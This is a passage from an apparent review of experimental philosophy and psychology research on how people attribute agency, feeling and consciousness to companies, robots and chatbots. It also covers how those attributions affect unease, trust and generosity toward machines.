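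Finally, Colombatto and colleagues asked only about ChatGPT, and Banks and Li only about AI, so their respondents had no person, animal or object to rate for comparison. Ladak and colleagues included an ant and an adult human alongside their machines. The 2024 respondents didn't rate an ant, or any other living thing, for memory or deciding, so ChatGPT's .59 can't be ranked above or below one.

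## When people say a machine plans or feels, what do they mean?

People can give the same survey rating and mean different things by it. Suppose someone rates a robot vacuum cleaner's ability to plan at 40 out of 100. She may believe that it thinks ahead, or she may mean only that it covers a room in a sensible order, without implying that it has an inner life. She may be talking loosely, as people do when they say that a car doesn't want to start, or playing along, as viewers do with a cartoon character. Or she may have no opinion and have picked a number because the survey asked for one.

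If she thinks the machine thinks ahead, she should expect it to cope when somebody moves the furniture, but she need not expect this if she is only playing along. A follow-up question could often show which reading a person intends, but most of the surveys about machines asked only for a rating. Experimental philosophers offer more help, since they test claims about ordinary concepts by asking people with no philosophical training about vignettes (short invented stories) and odd sentences.

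### Can a company feel regret?

Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz opened this line of work in 2008 by asking whether ordinary people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. Sytsma and Machery report in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* that participants rated ten sentences about a fictional company, Acme Corp., from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences attributed states such as believing, intending and knowing to the company, and their average ratings ranged from 5.2 to 6.6. The other five attributed states that philosophers usually count as phenomenally conscious, such as great joy and excruciating pain, and their averages ranged from 2.1 to 4.7. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people think a company can have beliefs but not experiences, and that people must therefore have a concept of experience.

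The rating scale measures how a sentence sounds, though. Business reporters often write that firms want, intend and decide, so a person can give a high rating to a sentence with one of these verbs, such as a 7 for "Acme Corp. wants to change its corporate image", without believing that the company has a mind.

Sytsma and Machery objected to the other half of the result, arguing that people may find it odd to say that Acme feels joy simply because a company can't show joy by smiling or laughing. They had 22 University of Pittsburgh students rate a list of behaviours instead of mental states. Things that companies do, such as suing a rival, averaged between 6.2 and 6.7, while things that only individuals do, such as eating a burrito or walking the dog, averaged between 1.2 and 2.0. Another 51 students rated the original sentences, and the gap between the two kinds of mental state was about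 3.6 points, compared with 4.9 for the two kinds of behaviour. People don't need a concept of consciousness to know that a company can't eat a burrito, so the low rating for joy is poor evidence that they have one.

Knobe and Prinz's second argument avoids this problem because it compares two sentences about the same company. People were willing to say that Acme "regrets its recent decision" (6.1) but not that it "is feeling regret" (2.8). The same happened with being upset (5.3) and feeling upset (1.9). Sytsma and Machery noticed that only the sentences without "feeling" mentioned what the regret was about. When they moved that detail to the "feeling" sentences, people rated those sentences slightly higher than the others.

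They took the reversal to undermine the original finding, but putting the two experiments together suggests otherwise.

| Sentence about Acme | Without "feeling" | With "feeling" |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, with what it is about | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Regret alone | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Upset, with what it is about | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Upset alone | 3.0 | 1.9 |

Once the sentences match in this respect, the one with "feeling" scores lower in every row. This is only suggestive, because each row compares different people in different experiments and "Acme Corporation regrets" is unnatural English. A third experiment by Sytsma and Machery used a properly matched pair. Participants first read a story in which a stockbroker defines depression as a drop in activity that leaves time for reflection. Ratings for "is depressed" and "is feeling depressed" were nearly equal, at 4.1 and 4.0. With 48 participants, the experiment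 had about a three in four chance of detecting a large effect and a smaller chance of detecting a modest one. It is still unclear whether the word "feeling" marks a special kind of state for ordinary speakers.

### A robot that sees red but feels no pain

Sytsma and Machery wanted a test case that was an individual and behaved like a person in the relevant situation but was clearly not a person, so they chose a robot called Jimmy. In the version of the story reproduced in Sytsma's *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Jimmy has a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. Researchers put it in a room with a red, a green and a blue box and tell it to put the blue one in front of the door. It does this without difficulty on several days, even though the order of the boxes changes. Other participants read the same story about Timmy, a normal undergraduate.

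Philosophers tend to treat seeing red and feeling pain as the same kind of state, since there is something it is like to do either. If ordinary people shared that view, they should grant both to the robot Jimmy or deny both. Instead, they tended to say that Jimmy saw red but felt neither pain nor anger. *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (Sytsma and Machery, 2009) concludes that philosophers and ordinary people understand subjective experience in markedly different ways. It suggests that the ordinary understanding depends on valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. Sytsma has since questioned the valence explanation.

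The result is unexplained, but it supports the suspicion that the survey of 251 robots overstated how much feeling people see in robots by counting sensing as part of experience.

Fiala, Arico and Nichols, three other philosophers, suspected that participants had said Jimmy "saw" red because they had no other way to report that it had processed the colour. They offered a list of statements to tick, including "detected green" and "saw green". Only 28% (7 of 25) ticked "saw" for the robot, compared with 57% (16 of 28) for the student. This fits the forced-answer reading, in which people offered only one word use it for the nearest thing they mean.

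But it is strange that only half of the participants agreed that Timmy, the student, had detected green, since he is a normal person who picked out the right box. Sytsma argued that the checklist was lowering all the numbers, perhaps because people treated "detected" and "saw" as synonyms and ticked only one. He repeated the study with 90 people, and 42% ticked "saw" for the robot and 67.5% for the student. He then changed "saw blue" to "saw the blue box", to match the other statements, and gave the new list to another 100 people. Slightly more than half of those who read about Jimmy, the robot, ticked "saw". Even so, the gap of about 25 points in the 90-person study suggests that some people are less willing to say that a machine "saw" something than that a person did.

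Sytsma (2018), in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, discusses a related reply, that "sees red" has two meanings. A supermarket scanner sees a barcode in the sense that it picks up information, while a person sees a sunset in a richer sense. Sytsma had reported that answers about Jimmy did not cluster at both ends of the scale, as they should if some people had one meaning in mind and some the other. That is reasonable evidence that people were not split between the two meanings, but the answers would look the same if nearly everyone had the informational meaning in mind.

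Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, found limits to what researchers can learn from robots as test cases. He also found that people have something like the philosophers' notion of qualia (the felt qualities of experience), but think of them as physical.

### Brains, bodies and the word "pain"

Bryce Huebner's experiments, published in 2010, varied whether a character was a human or a robot and, separately, whether it had a human brain or a computer processor. Each of the four combinations had 22 to 25 readers, who said how strongly they agreed that the character believed that 2 + 2 = 4 and that it felt pain.

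The four characters did not differ significantly on belief, but on pain the ordinary human differed from all three of the others. Participants were divided over whether the mixed cases felt pain. Of the 25 who read about a human with a processor, 11 agreed that he felt pain, 8 disagreed and 6 did neither. For the robot with a human brain, 9 agreed, 7 disagreed and 7 did neither. A second experiment, about feeling happy, also found a gap between the ordinary human and the characters with processors.

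Huebner concluded that what a thing is made of has little effect on whether people say it has beliefs, but much more effect on whether they say it has feelings. The groups were small, and the overall difference on belief (p = .083) was not far from the usual significance threshold, so material may matter a little for belief too. Still, the conclusion fits the Acme and Jimmy results. People will say that almost anything believes, intends or sees if it behaves suitably, but they need more than that to say it feels pain.

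Reuter's review, *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, describes a vignette about soldiers who are seriously injured in battle but behave normally and deny feeling any pain until the fighting is over. Most philosophers would say that a soldier who feels no pain has no pain, but about 70% of participants answered that he has pain and doesn't feel it. Reuter and Sytsma concluded that most people think of pain as something located in the body. Other researchers have objected that the ordinary concept of pain varies with context or has several meanings.

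If many people think of pain as something in the body, a rating of zero for a machine's pain is also ambiguous. The rater may believe that the machine has no inner life, or only that it has no living body that could hurt. Participants who denied that a simple robot could feel pain tended to explain that it was metal, mechanical or non-biological. A person could therefore give ChatGPT zero for pain because it has no body and still wonder whether it has experiences of some kind.

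Asking about consciousness directly doesn't solve this, because "consciousness" is hardly an everyday word. Reuter reports that it appears about 21,000 times in a large corpus of American English, but roughly 13,000 of those uses are in academic articles and scientific blogs, and many of the others mean being awake. In a database of children's conversations, "hurt" appears 4,348 times and "itch" 43 times, but Reuter found only one use of a word like "conscious", by a nine-year-old reading a story about a sick rabbit. Respondents who rated ChatGPT's consciousness were using a word that many of them rarely need. Their answers correlated with their ratings of its emotions, but they may not have had the philosophers' question in mind.

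### Ten attitudes behind one sentence

Two people can both say "the chatbot is conscious," understand the sentence the same way, and differ in whether they believe it. Peters lists ten attitudes a speaker might have toward the claim, ordered roughly from the weakest commitment to the strongest.

| Attitude | Why the person says it | Do they believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic pretence | To gain something, such as customers | No |
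| Conformist affirmation | It seems to be the expected answer | No |
| Allegiance affirmation | To show loyalty to a group, such as a fan forum | No |
| Imaginative affirmation | To enjoy the conversation, as with fiction | Only in imagination |
| Acceptance | As a working assumption, for example out of caution | No, but they act on it |
| In-between belief | Sincerely, although some of their reactions don't fit | Partly |
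| Unbiased belief | The evidence they have seems to support it | Yes, and they would change their mind |
| Biased belief | Wishes or habits protect it from counterevidence | Yes |
| Non-bizarre delusion | A fixed and implausible conviction that harms their life | Yes |
| Bizarre delusion | A similar conviction with fantastical content, such as a godlike AI | Yes |

Peters's example of strategic pretence is the company behind Replika, which markets its companion chatbot as an "empathetic friend" but explains on a help page that the chatbot isn't sentient. His example of unbiased belief is a first-time user who knows little about AI, meets a fluent chatbot and concludes that it is conscious. This person may be wrong but isn't unreasonable, since people also ordinarily infer one another's consciousness from behaviour.

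Peters's taxonomy is conceptual and gives no figures for how common each of the ten attitudes is. Strategic pretence and allegiance probably explain few of the survey answers, because anonymous respondents on a paid website have no customers or forum to impress. Conformity is a more likely explanation, because asking people how conscious ChatGPT is may seem to presuppose that the question is serious. Acceptance is difficult to detect from a rating even in principle, because someone who treats chatbots as conscious as a precaution might give the same number as someone who believes they are.

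### Users who say both things

Interviews let people explain themselves, and some describe the same AI as both a mind and a program. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, interviewed 52 Chinese adults aged 18 to 35 who had emotional relationships with AI. Most were women, and 35 of the 52 described the relationship as romantic. Twenty-one (40%) spoke of the AI as having independent consciousness, and 14 (27%) acknowledged that it was a program driven by data. Chen and colleagues report that these acknowledgments often came up in the same discussions as the talk of consciousness, and describe the users as willingly suspending disbelief.

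The published counts don't show how many of the 21 were also among the 14, so we can't conclude that a quarter of the users held both views. The researchers also chose these users because they were emotionally involved with AI. But the interviews show that the same person can make both statements without any sign of confusion. In Peters's terms, this could be imaginative affirmation or in-between belief, depending on what the person did when it mattered.

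Chen and colleagues call this theme "perceived agency", which they define as seeing the AI as having autonomous consciousness and genuine emotions. Most mind perception researchers would classify both as experience, so Chen and colleagues' "agency" has almost nothing in common with the planning and self-control that Ladak and colleagues measured.

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, studied 22 adults who talked for a month with a chatbot called Day. One participant said, "It has a mind of its own." People also say this about simple objects such as shopping trolleys, so the phrase alone shows little, but Day did have a strategy for its conversations, which the researchers had given it without telling the participants. Participants attributed more intention to Day when it kept pressing them on a subject, and felt it was taking over when it said it was bored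 and changed the topic.

At the end of the study, the researchers showed participants Day's instructions. Some found this empowering, while others felt what Yun and colleagues describe as "puppet-string" disenchantment. Disenchantment is hard to explain if these people had only been speaking loosely, since someone who says that a trolley has a mind of its own isn't disappointed to learn how its wheels work.

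### What people say and what they predict

Researchers measure mind perception explicitly by asking people questions, and implicitly by recording what people do or expect without asking them whether the machine has a mind. One implicit measure is the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists designed for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally now has a false belief will predict that she will look in the basket. Researchers can put a robot in Sally's place and see whether people predict its behaviour in the same way.

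Banks and Li summarize earlier experiments in which most of these implicit indicators, including the Sally–Anne test and predictions of behaviour, did not match what people said about a robot's mind. In other research they cite, implicit and explicit perceptions matched only for emotions. Other evidence links treating machines socially to automatically humanizing them, but not to a stated belief that they are humanlike. Banks and Li suggest that people may see a mind in a machine while interacting with it and deny afterwards that it has one.

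That explanation may be right for emotions, but there is a simpler one for the Sally–Anne test. To predict that a robot will look in the basket, a person needs to think only that it stored the marble's location and hasn't updated it. The same reasoning works for a satnav with an old map. The prediction therefore requires only a functional reading of "believes", so someone can predict the robot's behaviour perfectly and still deny that it has a mind without contradicting herself.

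Implicit measures would be more revealing for feeling, because a functional account of it is harder to give. Peters gives the example of a user who sincerely denies that chatbots are conscious but feels guilty after insulting one. Five of the 52 people Chen and colleagues interviewed reported guilt, for instance after neglecting their AI. But people also cry over characters in novels, and few would say this shows that they unconsciously believe the characters exist. Peters notes that studies of AI consciousness have so far relied entirely on self-report, so there are no implicit data on that question to compare with the ratings.

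### How much weight each rating can bear

"Plans" is easy to understand as a description of what a system does. A chess program searches through possible moves and picks a sequence that leads to a win, and people naturally call that planning, whether or not the program experiences anything. "Feels pain" is much harder to understand this way. An engineer could say that a robot with damage sensors feels pain when they fire, but most people would consider this a stretch, and participants who were willing to say that Jimmy saw red would not say that it felt pain.

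This makes the level of an agency rating hard to interpret. Suppose half of the respondents take planning in the functional sense and give a game-playing program 75, while the other half think planning requires conscious thought and give it 5. The average is 40, about what Cicero, the highest-rated machine in the survey by Ladak and colleagues, received for agency. Yet no respondent thinks the program plans moderately well, and the two halves might agree on every fact about what it can do. A wide spread of answers could be a sign of this problem, but it could also come from real disagreement about the program's abilities. Researchers could settle the matter by asking separately whether the system can work out steps towards a goal and whether it thinks about its goals.

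Comparing machines within the same survey is safer than comparing machines with animals, because people should interpret the questions in a similar mix of ways for each machine. They may use the functional reading for a vacuum cleaner and the fuller one for a cat, in which case the two scores measure different things.

Low experience ratings can support firmer conclusions. Companies, simple robots and chatbots all get low ratings for pain under several methods, and it's hard to see what people could mean by a zero except that the thing doesn't feel pain. The low ratings may partly reflect a machine's lack of a body, so they support a claim about pain and similar feelings but not necessarily about consciousness in general.

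High experience ratings are the hardest to interpret. Only a minority of respondents give them, and each rating could reflect a sincere belief, playing along, caution or a misclick. A researcher who wants to know how many people really believe that a chatbot suffers would have to go back to those respondents and ask what they would do about it.

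## What raises or lowers a machine's ratings?

The surveys of robots and chatbots compare machines that differ in many ways at once. The game-playing program Cicero and the robot puppy Jennie differ in body, purpose and behaviour, so the gap between their scores doesn't show which difference people responded to. A researcher can find out by changing one thing about a machine, randomly assigning people to one version or the other, and comparing their ratings. Most experiments on machines change more than one thing, because altering a robot's face or manner usually alters other features too. Participants also tend to watch a video or read a description, and rarely interact with the machine themselves.

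### A face, some wiring and a computer that feels

Gray and Wegner wanted to explain the uncanny valley, which Mori proposed in 1970. According to Mori, people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until a close but imperfect resemblance makes them unnerving. Gray and Wegner suspected that a humanlike face makes a robot seem able to feel, which unsettles people because they believe machines cannot.

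In one study, 120 people recruited at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, watched a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar. One version showed its humanlike face, and the other showed it from behind, with only wiring and electrical parts visible. On scales from 1 to 5, participants rated the robot's capacity for pain and fear (experience) and for planning and self-control (agency), as well as how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt.

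The face raised ratings of experience from 1.30 to 1.71 (about .5 of a standard deviation) and unease from 1.32 to 1.77 (about .65). Agency ratings barely differed, at 1.87 with the face and 2.00 without it. People who gave higher experience ratings also reported more unease, while agency ratings did not predict unease. But all of these averages are in the bottom quarter of the scale, so the typical participant was only slightly uneasy and still thought that Kaspar felt almost nothing. The videos also differed in viewpoint, which Broadbent and colleagues later pointed out could itself explain the result.

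The second experiment took appearance away. Each of 45 people read about a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray, in one of three versions.

| Description of the computer | Rated agency | Rated experience | Unease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like a normal computer, but much more powerful | 1.83 | 1.03 | 1.22 |
| Can plan ahead and act with self-control | 3.97 | 1.03 | 1.36 |
| Can feel hunger, fear and other emotions | 1.83 | 4.53 | 3.27 |

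The large jumps in the middle columns mostly confirm that people had read the description, since the questions covered the same capacities. The unease column is more informative. People found the computer described as able to feel far more unnerving than the ordinary one, but the computer described as able to plan was not detectably more unnerving. The feeling description raised ratings of feeling by 3.5 points, while the planning description raised ratings of planning by 2.1. That difference is much too small to explain why unease rose by 2.05 points for the feeling computer and only .14 for the planning one.

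In a third experiment, 44 people read about a man. Their unease averaged 2.88 when he was described as unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear, compared with 1.88 when he was normal and 1.98 when he couldn't plan or set goals. People were therefore uneasy when their expectations were violated, whether by a machine that could feel or a man who couldn't. Gray and Wegner concluded that people see feeling as fundamental to humans and fundamentally missing from machines. They inferred this from people's reactions, but when they asked 28 others directly, agency words described both typical humans and typical computers better than experience words did.

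### Did the link with unease hold up?

The later studies reviewed in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) partly support the 2012 result. People found robots eerier after reading that the robots could feel than after reading that they could act, and researchers have since found that describing chatbots and smart speakers as able to feel has the same effect. In another study, removing humanoid robots' apparent feelings made them less uncanny. Unlike in the 2012 result, though, robots that could act were eerier than robots presented as mere tools. Agency may also unsettle people a little, and an experiment with about 15 people per group could easily miss that.

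The same review's strongest evidence against the claim is a meta-regression, an analysis that compares effects across many studies. It found that a machine's physical appearance often affects eeriness more than describing the machine as able to feel does, and that the effect of a description became negligible when participants could also see the machine. The Delta-Cray result may therefore depend on participants having had no machine to look at. It would still be relevant to chatbots, most of which have no body.

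Other explanations of the uncanny valley don't depend on seeing a mind in the robot. *Understanding the Uncanny* attributes aversion to humanlike robots to atypical features and to uncertainty about whether something is a robot or a person. Gray and Wegner themselves note that monkeys show uncanny reactions, which makes it unlikely that seeing a mind is always the cause. A robot's behaviour also affects how eerie it seems. In *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, the very humanlike robot Geminoid HI-2 was rated eerier than the more mechanical Robovie R2 (3.31 against 3.01), and robots that behaved negatively were rated eerier than those that behaved positively by almost the same margin (3.30 against 3.03).

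Broadbent and colleagues tested the effect of a robot's appearance in person. A wheeled healthcare robot took the blood pressure of 30 students and staff three times, once with a humanlike face on its screen, once with a silver face that had blank holes for eyes, and once with no face. Participants attributed the most mind to the robot when it had the humanlike face. They attributed only a moderate amount of mind to it when it had the silver face, but found that version eerier. This suggests that seeing a mind in a machine is not the main source of unease.

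Jang and colleagues ran the experiment closest to present-day chatbots. They had 193 Korean students hold a scripted counselling session with "Cure", an AI counsellor that appeared either as a photograph of a woman or as a faceless robotic device. Cure gave the same information about stress, relationships and time management either as plain fact, as a hurtful experience someone else had told it about, or as a hurtful experience of its own, including negative feelings. In a separate check, 41 adults read all three versions and rated Cure's capacity for experience at 3.24, 3.78 and 4.34 respectively. The wording alone therefore raised rated experience by nearly a standard deviation from the first version to the last.

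| How close students felt to Cure (1 to 7) | Plain fact | Someone else's experience | Its own experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faceless device | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
| Photograph of a woman | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |

Jang and colleagues interpret the drop in the first row as a kind of uncanny valley, in which a strong claim to an inner life clashes with what people expect of a machine. Inappropriateness does not explain the drop, because students did not find the deepest disclosures more inappropriate than the others. However, the researchers did not measure eeriness, and students could feel less close to a counsellor without finding it creepy. The peak also comes from a single group of 31 students, left after the researchers removed another 21 whose answers arrived in a burst and looked unlike the rest. They report the results with those 21 included, but the pattern still needs repeating in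 other groups.

The second row is harder to reconcile with the 2012 account. These students had also been told that Cure was an AI, and they felt closest to it when it claimed the most feeling. Perhaps the photograph made the claim seem natural anyway. On the evidence so far, telling people that an unseen machine can feel tends to unsettle them, but perceived feeling is at best one of several reasons humanlike robots seem uncanny.

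### Autonomous, sentient, both or neither

Pauketat and colleagues found, in a much larger test, that people's views of what a machine can do and what it can feel are linked. The Delta-Cray experiment had also seemed to show that these views are separate, because describing a machine as having one kind of ability did not change its rating on the other at all.

In three pilot studies, 374 Americans defined autonomy and sentience in their own words, ranked the capacities that go with each, and tried out draft descriptions. Participants associated autonomy with independence, free will, self-control and choosing one's own goals. They associated sentience mainly with emotions, pleasure and pain, but also with self-awareness, humanlike intelligence and free will.

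In the four main experiments, 2,702 people read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information. The autonomous version can turn itself on at any time. In the example, it turns itself on when a breeze cools the room, drops its calculations and reads about wind instead. The non-autonomous version stays off until someone turns it on. The sentient version feels intense pleasure at the same breeze and stays content for a long time, while the non-sentient version feels nothing. Participants then rated Corion from 0 to 100 on six capacities for autonomy, such as deciding its own goals, and six for sentience, such as feeling pain.

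In the first experiment, participants read only about autonomy. The autonomous Corion scored 74.7 for autonomy and the non-autonomous one 11.6. The autonomous Corion also scored about 30 points higher for sentience, although the description had not mentioned feelings. In the second experiment, participants read only about sentience, and the sentient Corion scored about 37 points higher for autonomy. The third and fourth experiments gave everyone information about both capacities, in all four combinations. The table shows how much describing one capacity changed the rating of the other, in standard deviations. The figures for the last two experiments are calculated from the published F statistics.

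| Experiment | People | What participants read | Effect of sentience on rated autonomy | Effect of autonomy on rated sentience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy only | – | 1.30 |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience only | 1.64 | – |
| 3 | 741 | Both | .45 | .26 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Both, without the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" | .43 | .24 |

The spillover shrank by about three quarters or more once the description covered both capacities, so most of it in the first two experiments must have come from people inferring what they hadn't been told. People usually have to make such inferences in everyday life, because a product page may call a system autonomous without saying whether it feels. But the size of the effect outside the laboratory is uncertain, because Pauketat and colleagues always compared systems described as having a capacity with systems described as lacking it, never with systems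 whose descriptions didn't mention it.

In the crossed experiments, sentience raised rated autonomy by nearly twice as much as autonomy raised rated sentience. Removing the labels made almost no difference, so the word "sentience" can't be the reason. A likelier explanation is familiarity, since nearly everything people know to have feelings also moves about and makes choices. Pauketat and colleagues observe that people can easily imagine a machine that acts on its own and feels nothing, such as a Roomba, but have trouble imagining one that feels and cannot act on its own. This fits the studies that found the dimensions of body, heart and mind, in which free will grouped with hunger and pain rather than with memory or working toward a goal.

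People's ratings of agency and experience are clearly distinguishable but not fully independent. The 2007 scores were uncorrelated because the method made them so, which doesn't show whether changing one belief changes the other. The Corion experiments show that it does, slightly. In the crossed experiments, each description moved its own rating by 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations and the other rating by less than half of one. People seem to hold two separate beliefs and treat each as weak evidence for the other, with feeling as the stronger evidence.

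The contrast with the Delta-Cray is partly due to sample size. With about 15 people per group, the 2012 experiment could have missed a spillover of .45, but is unlikely to have missed one of 1.64. The questions also differed. Gray and Wegner asked about planning and self-control, while Pauketat and colleagues asked about abilities such as deciding one's own goals, which are closer to having a will of one's own. People might well think that a computer that feels fear also wants things for itself, without thinking that it plans any better.

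Pauketat and colleagues also used a general measure of mind that covers both thinking and feeling. Sentience raised scores on it much more than autonomy did (by about 2.0 versus .7 standard deviations in the largest experiment). Some of that gap comes from the study's design, because the measure includes having feelings and participants had just read that the sentient Corion has them.

### The same robot with a different manner

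A machine's behaviour can change its ratings even when its task stays the same. For *Mind Perception in HRI*, Cucciniello, Sangiovanni and colleagues (2023) filmed the humanoid robot Pepper giving a man the same attention test in different styles. The friendly Pepper had yellow eyes, gestured as it spoke, used informal language and encouraged him. The neutral one had white eyes, looked away and gave no feedback. The authoritarian one had red eyes, stared and reminded him that time was running out.

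Participants watched two of the videos online, then chose which robot better reflected each of the 18 capacities from the 2007 survey. The 60 people who compared the friendly and neutral robots chose the friendly one for an average of 6.95 of the 11 experience items and 4.68 of the seven agency items. An even split would be 5.5 and 3.5.

The friendly robot's agency advantage came from emotion recognition (88% of participants favored it), communication (88%) and thought (75%). The two robots did not differ significantly on memory (60%), planning (57%) or self-control (43%). On the experience items, participants attributed more pleasure and joy to the friendly robot and more fear and rage to the neutral one.

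The question forced a choice, so even participants who thought neither robot could get hungry had to pick one. The 88% figure for the friendly Pepper is therefore evidence that it seems warmer, but not that anyone believes it can get hungry.

An edible robot produced a clearer contrast between agency and experience. For *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, Shimoyama, Kume and colleagues (2026) made a small robot out of gelatin, sugar and apple juice, with arms and eyes drawn in edible ink. It sways when air is pumped into its two chambers. They showed 1,094 Japanese adults two videos of it. In one, inspired by God in the 2007 survey, the robot calmly gives a person advice in a low synthetic male voice. In the other, inspired by the survey's infant, it coos, acts frightened of an inflating toy, acts angry and moves along with a bell.

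Agency ratings were much higher for the adviser, and experience ratings were much higher for the baby (r = .80 and .72). Shimoyama and colleagues set the analysis to extract two factors, so the study can't show that there are exactly two. It also can't show which cue caused the differences, because the videos differed in voice, language and events, and in the second one a person names the robot's emotions aloud. It does show that people's ratings of the same gelatin robot can move in opposite directions on the two dimensions within a few minutes.

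### Robots that people harm on purpose

Ratings can also change when someone harms a machine, an effect psychologists call the harm-made mind. The theory is that people understand a wrong as something one party does to another who suffers it, so when they read about deliberate cruelty, they see the victim as able to suffer, even if it is a robot.

Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments, with 429 and 677 people, for *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*. Participants read about a robot called George and his caretaker, Dr. Richardson, who either re-oils George's circuits or stabs a scalpel into his sensors. In some versions George could detect and show emotions, and in others he had no emotional abilities. Participants then rated their agreement that George can feel pain on a scale from 1 to 7.

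| George's rated capacity for pain | Experiment 1, not harmed | Experiment 1, harmed | Experiment 2, not harmed | Experiment 2, harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects and shows emotions | 2.61 | 2.95 | 2.14 | 2.73 |
| No emotional abilities | 1.84 | 2.09 | 1.34 | 1.57 |

Harm raised the pain ratings in both experiments, by .24 and .29 of a standard deviation. The description of George's emotions raised them more, by .59 and .80. Harm had about the same effect on the ratings of both kinds of robot. No group's average reached the midpoint of 4, and reading about the scalpel mainly made people less likely to choose "strongly disagree".

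Harm changed almost none of the ratings except pain. The average across all the capacities was practically the same whether or not Dr. Richardson had harmed George. Wieringa and colleagues found two opposing effects behind this, a positive one through pain and a negative one that remained after they controlled for pain. They suggest that people may deny the robot a mind to justify the harm, which would be a form of dehumanization.

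A simpler explanation may be that the scalpel raised people's answers to the pain question and to nothing else. People who see more mind in George generally also give him higher pain ratings, so a reader who gave a harmed George a 3 for pain would tend to see less mind in him than a reader who gave an unharmed George a 3. Controlling for pain would then produce a negative effect of harm even if nobody had dehumanized him. The published effects nearly cancel in both experiments (.13 against −.18, and .20 against −.21), as we would expect if the scalpel changed only the pain ratings. It seems safest to conclude that cruelty makes people a little more willing to say that a robot can feel pain. Kindness may do something similar, since Pauketat and colleagues cite a study in which people who imagined a robot being treated kindly also saw more mind in it.

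### Which cues have anything to do with competence?

The experiments separate the cues for agency from the cues for experience fairly well, and they show that neither set has much to do with a machine's abilities.

| What researchers changed | Rated agency | Rated experience | The machine's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspar's face instead of its wiring | No clear change | Up | No task |
| Saying that a computer can feel | No change | Up | No task |
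| Saying that a computer can plan | Up | No change | Claimed, not shown |
| Saying that Corion is autonomous | Up | Up, less | Same duties |
| Saying that Corion is sentient | Up, less | Up | Same duties |
| Friendly instead of neutral Pepper | Up on social items | Up for pleasant feelings | Same test |
| Gelatin robot advises instead of cooing | Up | Down | Prewritten script |
| Harming George | No clear change | Up for pain only | No task |

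Faces, emotional sounds, first-person talk about feelings and deliberate harm affect ratings of experience. Fluent, reasoned speech and statements about planning, self-control and choosing one's own goals affect ratings of agency. A friendly manner affects both ratings. Shimoyama and colleagues cite earlier robot studies that fit this division, in which a humanlike appearance raised experience but not agency, while behaviour raised agency.

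None of these experiments had a machine do a task well for some participants and badly for others, which would directly test whether rated agency responds to performance. The only agency cue about competence was the statement that the Delta-Cray can plan ahead, and participants could not check it. The autonomous Corion has the same duties as the other Corion, and the only initiative readers see it take is abandoning its work. The gelatin robot's advice came from audio files on a computer. Pepper gave the same test in every style, and its friendliness had no reliable effect on ratings of its planning and memory, the items closest to ability.

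Better performance doesn't always raise a machine's ratings. Cucciniello and colleagues cite studies in which people saw more intention in agents that were unpredictable or performed poorly. People have little reason to wonder about the intentions of a reliable machine, but one that keeps making mistakes can easily seem to be making them on purpose.

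## How do the ratings affect trust, blame and moral concern?

In the 2007 survey, ratings of agency correlated with how much a target deserved punishment, and ratings of experience with how painful it would be to harm it, but only one of the 13 targets was a machine. In several later studies, the same people rated a machine's mind and how much they trusted or blamed it. A few experiments have instead changed what people believe about the machine. This helps separate the effect of the belief from other ways in which people who see feelings in chatbots may differ from people who don't.

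### Giving money to a bot

Two games from experimental economics measure generosity and trust by how much money one player gives another. In the Dictator Game, one player receives some money and decides how much to pass to another player, who has no say. The giver gains nothing by passing money on, so economists treat the amount as a measure of altruism.

In the Trust Game, the first player chooses how much money to pass to the second player. That amount is tripled, and the second player decides how much to send back. If the first player has $10 and passes all of it, the second player gets $30, and sending half back leaves each of them with $15. If the second player keeps everything, the first ends up with nothing. The first player profits only if the second returns more than a third of the tripled sum, so the amount passed shows how much the first player expects to get back.

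Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, had people play both games with bots. They expected people to be more generous to a bot that seems able to feel, because altruism depends on empathy. They expected people to trust a bot that seems able to plan and act, because only such a partner can choose to reciprocate.

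In their main study, 730 Americans played each game with six bots, each with a different face. The faces ranged from plainly mechanical to fully human, with an uncanny one in between. The researchers made them by altering a picture of the humanoid robot Saya. After the games, participants rated each face for experience and agency.

Faces with higher experience ratings received more money in the Dictator Game, and faces with higher agency ratings received more in the Trust Game. Experience accounted for 91% of the variation in giving, and agency for 65% of the variation in trust. The percentages are this high because the analysis seems to use only six data points, one average per face. With six points, these percentages would give about the p-values that were published (.002 and .030).

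Six averages are too few to separate the two dimensions well. Both ratings generally rose as the faces became more human, and so did the money people gave in both games. The exception was the uncanny face, which people rated as more able to feel than the face before it but slightly less able to act. The money dropped at that face in both games, though more in the Trust Game. The drop in trust fits the hypothesis, but the hypothesis also predicts that people would give the uncanny face more in the Dictator Game. Oudah and colleagues also point out that people may have found some faces more attractive. This is plausible because the agency ratings closely followed the faces' pleasantness (r = .90).

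They therefore ran another experiment with 150 new people and changed only the text about the robot. One sentence said that the robot was or was not capable of feeling pain, and another that it was or was not capable of "planning actions and exercising self-control". Participants gave more in the Dictator Game to robots described as able to feel pain, whether or not the robots could plan. In the Trust Game, they passed more to robots described as able to plan and control themselves, whether or not the robots could feel pain.

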